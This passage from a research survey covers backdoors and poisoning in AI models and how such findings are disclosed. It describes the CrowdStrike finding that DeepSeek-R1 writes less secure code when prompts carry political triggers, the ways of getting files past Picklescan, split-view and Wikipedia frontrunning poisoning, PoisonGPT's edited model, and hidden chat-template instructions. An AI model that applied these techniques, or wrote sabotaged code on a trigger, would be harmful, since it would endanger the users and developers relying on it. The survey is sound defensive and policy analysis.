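The best-known ambiguous case involves DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the result.

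The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. The plain version described the model as an assistant that generates code. The others added a customer or setting, a political reference, or both, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". None of this had any bearing on the tasks. They sent every combination five times:

$$50\times121\times5=30{,}250\ \text{prompts per model}.$$

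Another language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also scored 85 of the answers to check the scoring model, which identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The company also found that the model wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

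The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of comparisons. Since there were 120 versions to compare with the plain prompt, a few such gaps would be unsurprising. A consistent pattern across many prompts about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be much harder to explain by chance. CrowdStrike says that several of these effects were statistically significant, but doesn't name the test or say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. The automatic judge may also have scored programs more severely if they contained politically charged names.

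Even if the effect is real, it would be of little use to an attacker as a backdoor, because its attack success rate would be 27.2% and its false trigger rate 19%. The gap between these two rates was usually far wider for the backdoors planted in earlier experiments. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the program the model wrote for a financial institution in Tibet wasn't valid code, so it wouldn't run and an attacker couldn't exploit it.

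CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then made it perform worse on unrelated tasks. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. Testing it would require training copies of the model with and without the political material and comparing their code.

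The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after producing a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch". The term refers to the refusals, which the user can see, and not to the insecure code. Readers of the headline *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) could easily take it to mean a hidden means of sabotage.

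A model's behaviour could depend on a phrase because of a deliberate backdoor, political training or associations picked up from ordinary text. Training examples that pair Tibet with deliberately unsafe programs could establish intent, but the controls from the contests can't. A flaw that was always the same and useful to a particular attacker would also raise suspicion. Microsoft similarly notes that "benign failures", as well as malicious changes, could produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

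Whatever the cause, companies that use the model for programming have a problem. CrowdStrike advises them to test a coding assistant where they will use it, because general benchmarks are unlikely to include the words that matter in that setting.

### What the lack of confirmed cases can mean

Learned backdoors may be rare. Malware gives a thief passwords and wallets immediately, but a learned backdoor is useless until someone deploys the model in a product and the trigger reaches it. Time and money are unlikely to be the main obstacles, since Paxton-Fear's demonstration took about an hour and cost less than $100. An attacker who wants lasting access to one company might think the wait is worthwhile, but would have little reason to put the model on a public site where researchers could examine it.

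Detection is also weak. In a test described in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded several models with malicious chat templates to Hugging Face. The platform's checks cover known malware, unsafe pickle files and other dangerous code, and include tools from two outside companies. These checks raised no warning on the example the researchers documented, even though the harmful instructions were in readable text. Such tools are even less likely to detect a learned backdoor, because it exists only as numbers in the model's weights.

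Düzgün's scan covered the whole site but checked templates and file layout, not what the weights had learned. No comparable search for learned backdoors seems to exist. The detector that flagged the toxic-comment classifier examined 49 models. Even if it misses no backdoors and that alarm was false, finding none in 49 randomly chosen models would still be compatible with backdoors in about 6% of models. Microsoft describes its work as groundwork for a practical scanner.

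A break-in at Hugging Face could spread altered models to many users at once. The company had a break-in in July 2026 and said it had seen no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Comparing model files with older copies can support such a statement.

Finally, someone may have found a backdoor and not disclosed it. A company that rejects a suspicious model during a private review gains little by announcing the finding, and an intelligence agency might not want the attacker to know the backdoor was discovered. Outsiders cannot estimate how often this happens.

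Weak detection is the best-evidenced explanation for the lack of reported backdoors, so that lack is a poor guide to how many carefully hidden ones exist. It is more informative about crude backdoors. If popular models often contained backdoors triggered by common phrases, users would probably have come across some by now, as they did with the reverse shells JFrog reported.

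## How individual findings were disclosed

Software security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw privately tells whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. This worked well for flaws in a model scanner and less completely for flaws in training datasets. It is poorly suited to learned backdoors because there may be nobody trustworthy to tell and nothing to patch.

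### The usual process

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws for many years. Its guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, describes how a case normally runs.

The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which can be a company or a single programmer who maintains the product. The vendor reproduces the flaw, decides how urgent it is and prepares a fix, which the finder can test. Until the fix is ready, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo. Open-source projects normally work in public, so OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells them to set up a private way to write the fix.

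Around the time the fix comes out, an authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue. Over 300 organisations could assign these numbers by the time HiddenLayer (2023) joined them. The finder and the vendor then publish their accounts, and users install the fix. CERT/CC counts installation as part of the process because a fix protects only the users who install it.

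A coordinator can help if the vendor doesn't answer or if many companies have to act together. CERT/CC often takes this role. FLARE-AI, a newer system for reporting flaws in AI products, can forward reports to CERT/CC, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

The embargo exists because announcing a flaw before anyone can fix it may help attackers more than users. But CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the embargo gets longer and more people know the secret. Someone else may also find the flaw independently. If attackers are already using the flaw, that is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

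### Three flaws in Picklescan

Hugging Face relies on Picklescan to check pickle files, so a flaw in that tool can expose users across the site. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways to get a malicious file past Picklescan.

Picklescan used a file's extension to decide how to read it. If an ordinary pickle file had an extension typical of PyTorch, the scan failed with an error and missed any malicious code in it. PyTorch checks the contents instead, so it loaded the file normally. The scan also failed if a file had a wrong checksum (a number used to detect damage), which PyTorch ignored. In both cases, the scanner and PyTorch handled the same file differently, as in the nullifAI attack.

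The remaining flaw was that Picklescan looked only for exact matches between the package names in a file and its list of dangerous packages. An attacker could call a function from a submodule of a listed package, and Picklescan would label the file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 June | JFrog reported the flaws to Picklescan's maintainers |
| 2 September | The maintainers fixed all three in version 0.0.31 |
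| 17 September | JFrog published the CVE records |
| 2 December | JFrog published a detailed post with attack code |

The maintainers took 65 days to release the fix, and users then had 15 days to install it before the CVE records appeared. The records contained much that attackers could use. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), which covers the file-name flaw, links to instructions for demonstrating the attack, and its *CVE-2025-10157* (2025), on the forbidden packages, links to a sample malicious file. The checksum record, available as CIRCL's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025), came out the same day. JFrog waited another eleven weeks, but the delay therefore concealed little.

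The sample file is hosted on Hugging Face. It is a researcher's test, like most of the malicious models in JFrog's 2024 count.

JFrog's post misleadingly calls the flaws "zero-day". The term normally means that a flaw became known, or attackers used it, before a fix existed. JFrog reports no such attack, and the fix had been out for three months when the post appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* repeated the term.

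JFrog also assigned the CVE numbers and gave each flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, although one still produced a "suspicious" label. It scored the attacks as requiring no user action, but the file does nothing until a person or an automated system loads it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact of two of the flaws as "partial".

JFrog sells products for checking and storing models, and recommends them in its post. It also argues for lists of forbidden functions over lists of permitted ones, provided a research team like its own keeps them up to date. But it also recommends safetensors, a format people can use without buying anything from JFrog. Picklescan's maintainers accepted and fixed all three flaws, so JFrog's commercial interest affected how it presented them more than their validity.

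### Two ways into a public dataset

Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but an attacker still has to get them into someone's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to do this and reported both attacks to the people who could prevent them.

The first attack, split-view poisoning, exploits datasets that contain web addresses instead of images. Such a dataset might list the address of a photograph with the caption "a red bicycle", and each user later downloads the photograph from that address. If the website's owner lets the domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and serve a different image. The publisher and the user then see different data at the same address.

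Carlini and colleagues compared the prices of expired domains with the number of images each had hosted. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they studied. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,800. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, so some of its domains had already expired by the day it was released. Domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images could be bought that day for less than $1,000 in total.

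The researchers tested whether this much control would be enough by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The attacker in this test couldn't change the captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time, and a similar attack made a safety filter reject a chosen image more than 90% of the time. These attacks are not backdoors, because neither planted a trigger that works on other inputs, but they show that changing the images alone can alter what a model learns.

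The second method, frontrunning, works on Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which keep whatever each article contained when it was copied. The snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a malicious edit shortly before the program reached an article.

An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives editors time to undo it. If the attacker makes every edit at the predicted copying time plus an adjustment $a$, the share of edits that reach the snapshot is at least

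$$\mathcal A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big(1-p_{\mathrm{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\mathrm{high}})\big)\cdot \mathbf 1\big[\hat t_i+a\le t_i^{\mathrm{low}}\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles and $\hat t_i$ is the predicted copying time of article $i$. The true time lies between $t_i^{\mathrm{low}}$ and $t_i^{\mathrm{high}}$. The first factor is the chance that nobody undoes the edit before the latest possible copying time. The second is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible time and 0 otherwise. With the best choice of $a$, the result was 6.5% for English Wikipedia and ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% for the other languages the researchers studied. The higher results were often due to smaller Wikipedias having more predictable snapshots.

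The 6.5% estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing but doesn't account for other obstacles. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to poison such a large share of it. An attacker who needs only 250 documents would have to poison a tiny fraction of English Wikipedia's millions of articles.

### What the dataset maintainers fixed

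Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about split-view poisoning and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that a user's computer could discard any download that didn't match. Six datasets now include these hashes. The researchers also published the hashes they had and added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests they saw.

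They told researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, about frontrunning before releasing the paper, and Wikimedia acknowledged the problem. They suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Detecting vandalism took about 2.5 hours on average, so this would protect roughly

$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 90\%$$

of the articles from an edit made at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues report the adoption of hashes by the datasets, but no equivalent change to the snapshots.

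The hashes are only a partial fix. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A user who accepts only matching images loses more than 60% of those available. Comparisons that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft images that pass.

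The warning also seems to have had little effect on new datasets. Three released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes of their contents. The flaw was in a common way of building datasets, so every new developer can repeat it, and it can't be fixed once for all users the way a software vendor can fix a product.

### PoisonGPT: an altered model on a public site

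Carlini and colleagues avoided giving anyone poisoned data, but in 2023 Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool for verifying the origin of models, uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* how they used an existing method for editing individual facts to make GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The account they uploaded it from was called "EleuterAI", without the "h" in the group's name.

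The researchers wanted to show that users cannot tell where a model came from and that standard tests would miss the change. The altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language. This is weak evidence that standard tests would miss the change, because nobody would expect a test of toxic language to expose a false answer about the moon landing. A test of historical facts might have missed it too, but the researchers report no such test.

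The page warned users that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false answer, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the company had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the planned upload. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Users had downloaded it more than 40 times by then. Mithril kept a copy online under its own name.

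Hugging Face said that deliberately deceptive content broke its rules. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, agreed that the origin of models and data is a key problem, but called Mithril's framing an advertisement for the company. Mithril's article did ask readers to join a waiting list for its product, AICert. Hugging Face also had a reason to play down the demonstration, because it had taken place on its site.

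Huynh replied that the people who downloaded the model probably knew it had been altered and wanted to study it. He thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in a product, and said that one false fact in a fairly weak model could do little harm. He conceded that more coordination would have been useful "in retrospect", though mainly for presenting the findings.

His defence is plausible about harm, but it undermines the demonstration. If everyone who downloaded the model knew what it was, the upload showed that Hugging Face would host an altered model under a look-alike name, but not that the misspelled name could fool anybody. Mithril could have tested the hosting after telling a few people at Hugging Face, and could have run the benchmark without uploading anything.

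### Why a learned backdoor fits badly

Mithril announced its own alteration, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. If an auditor instead found a learned backdoor in a popular public model, the private report that normally goes to a vendor would go to the uploader, who might be the attacker. Warning the attacker would give them time to delete evidence or use the backdoor before anyone else knew about it. But an innocent uploader might have training records that would explain where the backdoor came from.

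The auditor can report the model to the platform instead, as the researchers who suspected a backdoor in a toxic-comment classifier did. Hugging Face removed the nullifAI models within a day, but a platform can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users also convert models to other formats, fine-tune them and merge them with others, which changes their hashes. A warning that lists the original file's hash wouldn't identify these modified copies, even if the backdoor still works in them.

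A learned backdoor can't be patched by correcting lines of code, as a programmer can do with the flaw that made Picklescan misread a file. The safest remedy is to return to a trustworthy base model, if one exists. Retraining can suppress a backdoor if the user knows the trigger, but each altered copy of the model needs its own repair and tests.

Users could use the trigger to test their own copies of the model, search their records for earlier attacks and block it in new inputs. Blocking the exact phrase might not be enough, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found backdoors that responded to fragments of their triggers. But publishing the trigger would also let anyone activate the backdoor in products that still contain it. This risk is smaller for the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because seeing one triggered input doesn't enable anyone to make another.

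A reasonable compromise would be to publish the model's name and known versions at once, give the trigger privately to companies known to use the model, and publish the trigger later. The private warning would not reach people who downloaded the model anonymously. With many companies under embargo, the trigger might also leak, and smaller users would then be the worst informed.

The recipient of a report and the possible remedy depend on what the researchers have found.

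| Finding | Who can act | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a scanner, such as those in Picklescan | The scanner's maintainers | A new version, then fresh scans of old files |
| A technique for altering models, such as Lazarus or BadEngram | Anyone who stores or distributes models | Tighter access and comparison with trusted copies |
| A particular model with a backdoor | The platform and everyone with a copy | Removal, a return to the base model, or retraining |

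Reports often confuse these different kinds of findings. Microsoft described Lazarus as a technique and did not reveal a backdoor in any product that users could stop using. A flaw in Picklescan doesn't show that a malicious model got past it. Split-view poisoning is also a technique, but Carlini and colleagues found ten datasets that were vulnerable to it, so they could notify specific people.

The CVE system was built for flaws in products. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) note in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* that it doesn't assign numbers to whole categories of flaw, which seems to exclude a general technique such as Lazarus. They ask what would change if a learning algorithm or a particular trained model could receive a CVE number. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers suit "discrete, fixable weaknesses" in software and mostly don't suit models, but it considers deliberate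 data poisoning a grey area. A backdoored model would fall in that grey area, because anyone with the trigger can reproduce the problem and it affects one identifiable model.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* treats the lack of coverage for poisoned models as a gap to close. Each company's view suits its business, since NVIDIA publishes its own models and Palo Alto Networks sells security products. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes the reporting of AI harms more generally as ad hoc.

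### Whether to publish the attack

Researchers also disagree about how much of an attack to publish. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that people who disclose flaws in machine learning should do more to provide working exploits. One reason is that many attacks ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system or changes in lighting. An attack that works in a realistic setting gives defenders a better idea of which flaws to fix first.

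The objection to publishing a working exploit is that it saves attackers effort too, and CERT/CC's warning about announcing problems that have no remedy applies more strongly when the announcement includes code. The case for publishing depends largely on whether users can already protect themselves. After the Picklescan fix, users could run JFrog's examples to check that an updated scanner caught them. Code that activated a backdoor in a model still in use would give most users no such protection.

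How much a publication adds to what attackers know also matters. Criminals were already buying expired domains to spread malware and steal data when Carlini and colleagues showed that buying them could also poison a dataset. Mithril edited GPT-J-6B with a method that was already public. Both disclosures mainly showed that an existing technique worked for another purpose, and withholding the code would have delayed a capable attacker only slightly.

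Carlini and colleagues published their methods and cost estimates in detail but placed strict limits on their experiments. They bought six expired domains for each dataset to find out whether people were still downloading it. They served only an error message in place of each image, and offered to return any domain whose owner had let it lapse by accident. They analysed 18 months of past Wikipedia edits to estimate how quickly editors respond. Test edits would have given a more accurate estimate, but the researchers considered them unethical and made no edits to Wikipedia.

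The researchers also looked for earlier attacks. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed owners and now served different images, which were advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a sample of its altered domains. With no known attack in progress, there was time to add hashes before publishing, which strengthened the case for publication.

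JFrog waited for the fix before releasing scripts and a harmless example that creates an empty file. Huynh and Hardouin linked to the full code for editing a model and kept the altered model available. This helped others reproduce their result, and the model's false answer posed little danger. Releasing a model backdoored to write insecure code would be more dangerous, particularly without a clear label, because someone could put it into use.

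In 2025, Pillar Security publicized an attack before there was an effective fix. Its *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* explained how an attacker could hide instructions in the chat template of a GGUF file. The company told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, in June, less than six weeks before going public on 9 July, according to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face* (2025). In later tests, described in Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, altered files still passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

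Pillar Security sells AI security, and the figures in the coverage make the threat look large. TechIntelPro puts the number of models at risk at more than 1.5 million, while Pillar's own post refers to hundreds of thousands of files. Both figures describe files that an attacker could imitate or alter, not files that anyone had altered.

About 16 months after the announcement, Düzgün found five models on Hugging Face with malicious templates. The attackers may have learned the method from Pillar or worked it out from the public description of the format. Düzgün could look for such templates because the method was known. His discovery doesn't show whether Pillar should have waited, but the platform's scanners would have needed a fix either way.

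## Surveys of disclosure policies and proposals to change them

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's AI product usually begins with the company's disclosure policy, which explains where to send reports and which flaws qualify. These policies seldom deal with backdoors. Several groups have proposed better ways to report AI flaws, but designed them mainly for other problems.

### What AI vendors accept

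Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. To leave out companies that merely advertise AI, they chose vendors from nine product lists published by the market research firm Gartner, covering model providers, code assistants, data science platforms and similar products. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, through web searches and on the main platforms for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report valid flaws.

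The researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 21 gave only a contact address or similar channel. About 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing for reports, and 40% ran a bounty programme. Among model providers, 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws. Piao and colleagues divided what these policies said about AI into 422 passages. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and mostly agreed. One of them labelled the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

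| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The survey has no category for backdoors, so the researchers would have had to count any policy that mentioned them under another heading, probably data poisoning or supply chain. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors take poisoning seriously because six of the seven mentions accept it. But seven mentions can come from at most seven of the 264 vendors, or under 3%. Those vendors may also have been thinking of an outsider who corrupts their own training data, not of a backdoor in a model they downloaded. It is also unclear whether the supply-chain category covers backdoors.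 It belongs to a broader group of flaws in AI systems, and the survey's example for that group, from LangChain, concerns model file formats, which matter more for malicious files than for learned behaviour.

The survey also classifies 103 vendors as "restrictive", but only seven of them explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel, so the label makes the industry sound more hostile to AI reports than the evidence shows.

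### Policies and conduct

A company's written policy does not reliably predict how it will respond to a report. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a policy that did not mention AI flaws, yet it fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper sent the company evidence of a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. The evidence included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

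These are single cases. A fairer test of how vendors handle reports would be to send the same one to many of them and compare their responses. Boucher and Anderson did something similar when they told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack using invisible characters. According to Piao and colleagues, these reports got little response, and most model providers did not fix the problem at the time.

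The survey also omits the terms of ten private bounty programmes, which were inaccessible, and it describes policies as they stood in August 2025. For backdoors, a bigger limitation is that it covers only companies, because a backdoored model on a public site may come from an anonymous account with no disclosure policy.

### Why vendors exclude model behaviour

Eight vendors in the survey excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little security impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the results were hard to reproduce. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI said such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", so they are poorly suited to a bounty programme.

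These are sensible reasons not to pay for every bad answer a model gives, but they are weaker grounds for having no proper channel to report serious problems. Google has also said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They tried the feedback button Google offers instead and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no acknowledgement of their report. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least have a dedicated way to report harmful content and track the trends, though they don't argue that bounty programmes should cover it.

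Most of the vendors' objections don't apply to a confirmed backdoor. Anyone with the trigger can reproduce it, no developer intends it, and an attacker can use it to harm other people. OpenAI's objection about fixing models is stronger, but a vendor can withdraw the model or go back to a clean version. An unexplained pattern, such as DeepSeek-R1 writing less secure code after prompts about Tibet, would be much easier to reject as unreliable or of unclear impact.

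### Judging a model by its own description

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a system for reporting problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. An earlier version of their paper, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, sets out the procedure, which relies on the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model. The card would state the model's intent, with measurable targets where possible, and its scope, which lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope.

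A researcher would send the vendor sample inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the model card. The vendor would check whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could also examine confidential data from the vendor. Software would rerun the samples to confirm the flaw and repeat the test later in case the flaw returned.

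This procedure would work well for some backdoors. Few developers would claim they intended a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, and rerunning a prompt with a reliable trigger would reproduce the behaviour. Since a vendor could dismiss a handful of samples as ordinary mistakes, the researcher should include results without the trigger and, if possible, from the base model. A vague model card would be harder to overcome, and Cattell and colleagues consider the card of one Mistral base model too sparse for their procedure.

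The more serious problem is that the report goes to the vendor first. Cattell and colleagues assume that vendors want to learn about flaws. That assumption is reasonable for biased hiring software, but not for a model whose uploader may have planted the backdoor. The panel would then have to accept reports directly. It would also have to protect the stored samples, because they would contain the trigger.

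### One form for many recipients

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors that calls for legal protection for outside researchers and shared systems for reporting flaws. Some of the same people then built such a system, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to about 20, so anyone warning several organisations had to fill in quite different forms.

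FLARE-AI has six required fields and accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. An early question is whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and the answer determines which questions follow. The researcher can then download the resulting machine-readable report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Each recipient, rather than FLARE-AI, assesses whether the report is correct.

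The system's most useful feature for reporting backdoors is the choice of recipients. It suggests recipients, including the developer of the affected model, but the researcher decides and can leave out an uploader they suspect. Hugging Face worked on the project, and a researcher could notify it about a model it hosts. But the system wouldn't identify the many other models that might have inherited the backdoor, because Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, explains that the demonstration version delivers reports to only a few organisations.

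### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal covers jailbreaks, especially those that work on many harmful requests or on several companies' models. They object to the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks. These agreements can prevent researchers from warning anyone else, even after the company fixes the jailbreak. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

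The short-term proposals are for developers to publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, accept reports all year and let an independent expert hear appeals. Researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers earlier.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over. It would verify researchers' identities, grade their reports by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researchers publish and pay them from a developer-supported fund. It would also publish figures on how long fixes take. Both authors have reported jailbreaks to developers and would benefit from better treatment, but their complaint about non-disclosure agreements is based on the programmes' published terms.

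A clearinghouse could receive a report about a backdoor without alerting the person who planted it, and could warn others while keeping the trigger secret. It would need different criteria to grade backdoors, because their seriousness depends on the attack success rate, the target behaviour and the number of products that use the model. Notification would also be harder, since a jailbreak affects a small number of developers, whereas a backdoor in an open-weight model could affect anyone who downloaded a copy.

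The argument about non-disclosure agreements applies to backdoors. Such an agreement might prevent an outside tester who found a backdoor in a company's model from warning the company's customers.

### Whether a backdoor can get a CVE number

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, products "modified to become malicious", including through backdoors, may count as vulnerabilities. The word "may" leaves the decision to the organisation that assigns the CVE number.

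An altered copy of a legitimate model fits this rule fairly well if the organisation treats a set of weights as a product. A model that an attacker built from scratch fits less clearly, because another rule excludes general-purpose code that is malicious by design. There must also be a security impact, so PoisonGPT's false answer about the moon landing would probably not qualify, but a trigger that made a model produce insecure code might.

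The rules also help distinguish a backdoor from a way of hiding one. Evading an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability, so BadBone's success against Neural Cleanse would probably not receive a CVE number. But an error in how a particular detector works can qualify, as the flaws in Picklescan did.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* offers two tests for whether a model should get a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and fix it. A confirmed backdoor could pass both tests, but even then NVIDIA often prefers checks on the model's provenance. The CVE Board has discussed a draft guide to numbering AI flaws. Its drafters likewise stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in models.

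Earlier flaws in model behaviour were handled inconsistently. A method of copying a machine-learning model built by the security company Proofpoint received a CVE number. According to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, a method of fooling Cylance's malware detector led to a public warning from CERT/CC but no CVE number. Piao and colleagues cite CERT/CC's 2024 review of its experience with AI cases for the view that such flaws are harder to classify, report and fix than ordinary ones.

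CERT/CC's staff now see it as a major problem that people tend to report a flaw to only one vendor, since other products may share it. Carnegie Mellon University says its specialists will review reports from FLARE-AI and contact other affected companies where necessary. They can also issue CVE numbers and public warnings. This process would suit a backdoor in a widely copied model, although the university gives no example of one.

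### Legal protection and duties to report

Researchers who probe a company's model may break the company's terms of use, so some policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the promise may not cover research on model behaviour if the policy excludes that subject. The legal risk is probably lower for researchers who study an open-weight model on their own computers, because they don't have to probe anyone's online service, though the model's licence may still set conditions.

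In July 2026, agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands published joint guidance on running disclosure programmes, including wording for a safe harbour, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The guidance may encourage more vendors to offer protection, but it doesn't give researchers a legal right to it.

Vendors may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue the company for negligence. A duty to report would weaken that incentive. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

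This duty would probably not apply to a researcher who found a backdoor, or to a company that found an unused one in a model it had downloaded. The case for reporting would be much stronger if an attacker had used the trigger against the company's customers, although the authorities would have to accept that a backdoor in the weights is a vulnerability in the product. The Act also covers severe security incidents, so a company might have to report a break-in that altered its own model even if nobody had used the trigger. People who share free models outside any business are largely exempt, including many who upload models to public sites.

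## How findings are used in model audits

A model audit is a structured examination of a model, its files and its origin. Auditors cannot follow every paper on backdoors, so they use much of the research indirectly, through catalogues of attacks, updated scanners, shared tests, company guidance or law.

### From research to checklists

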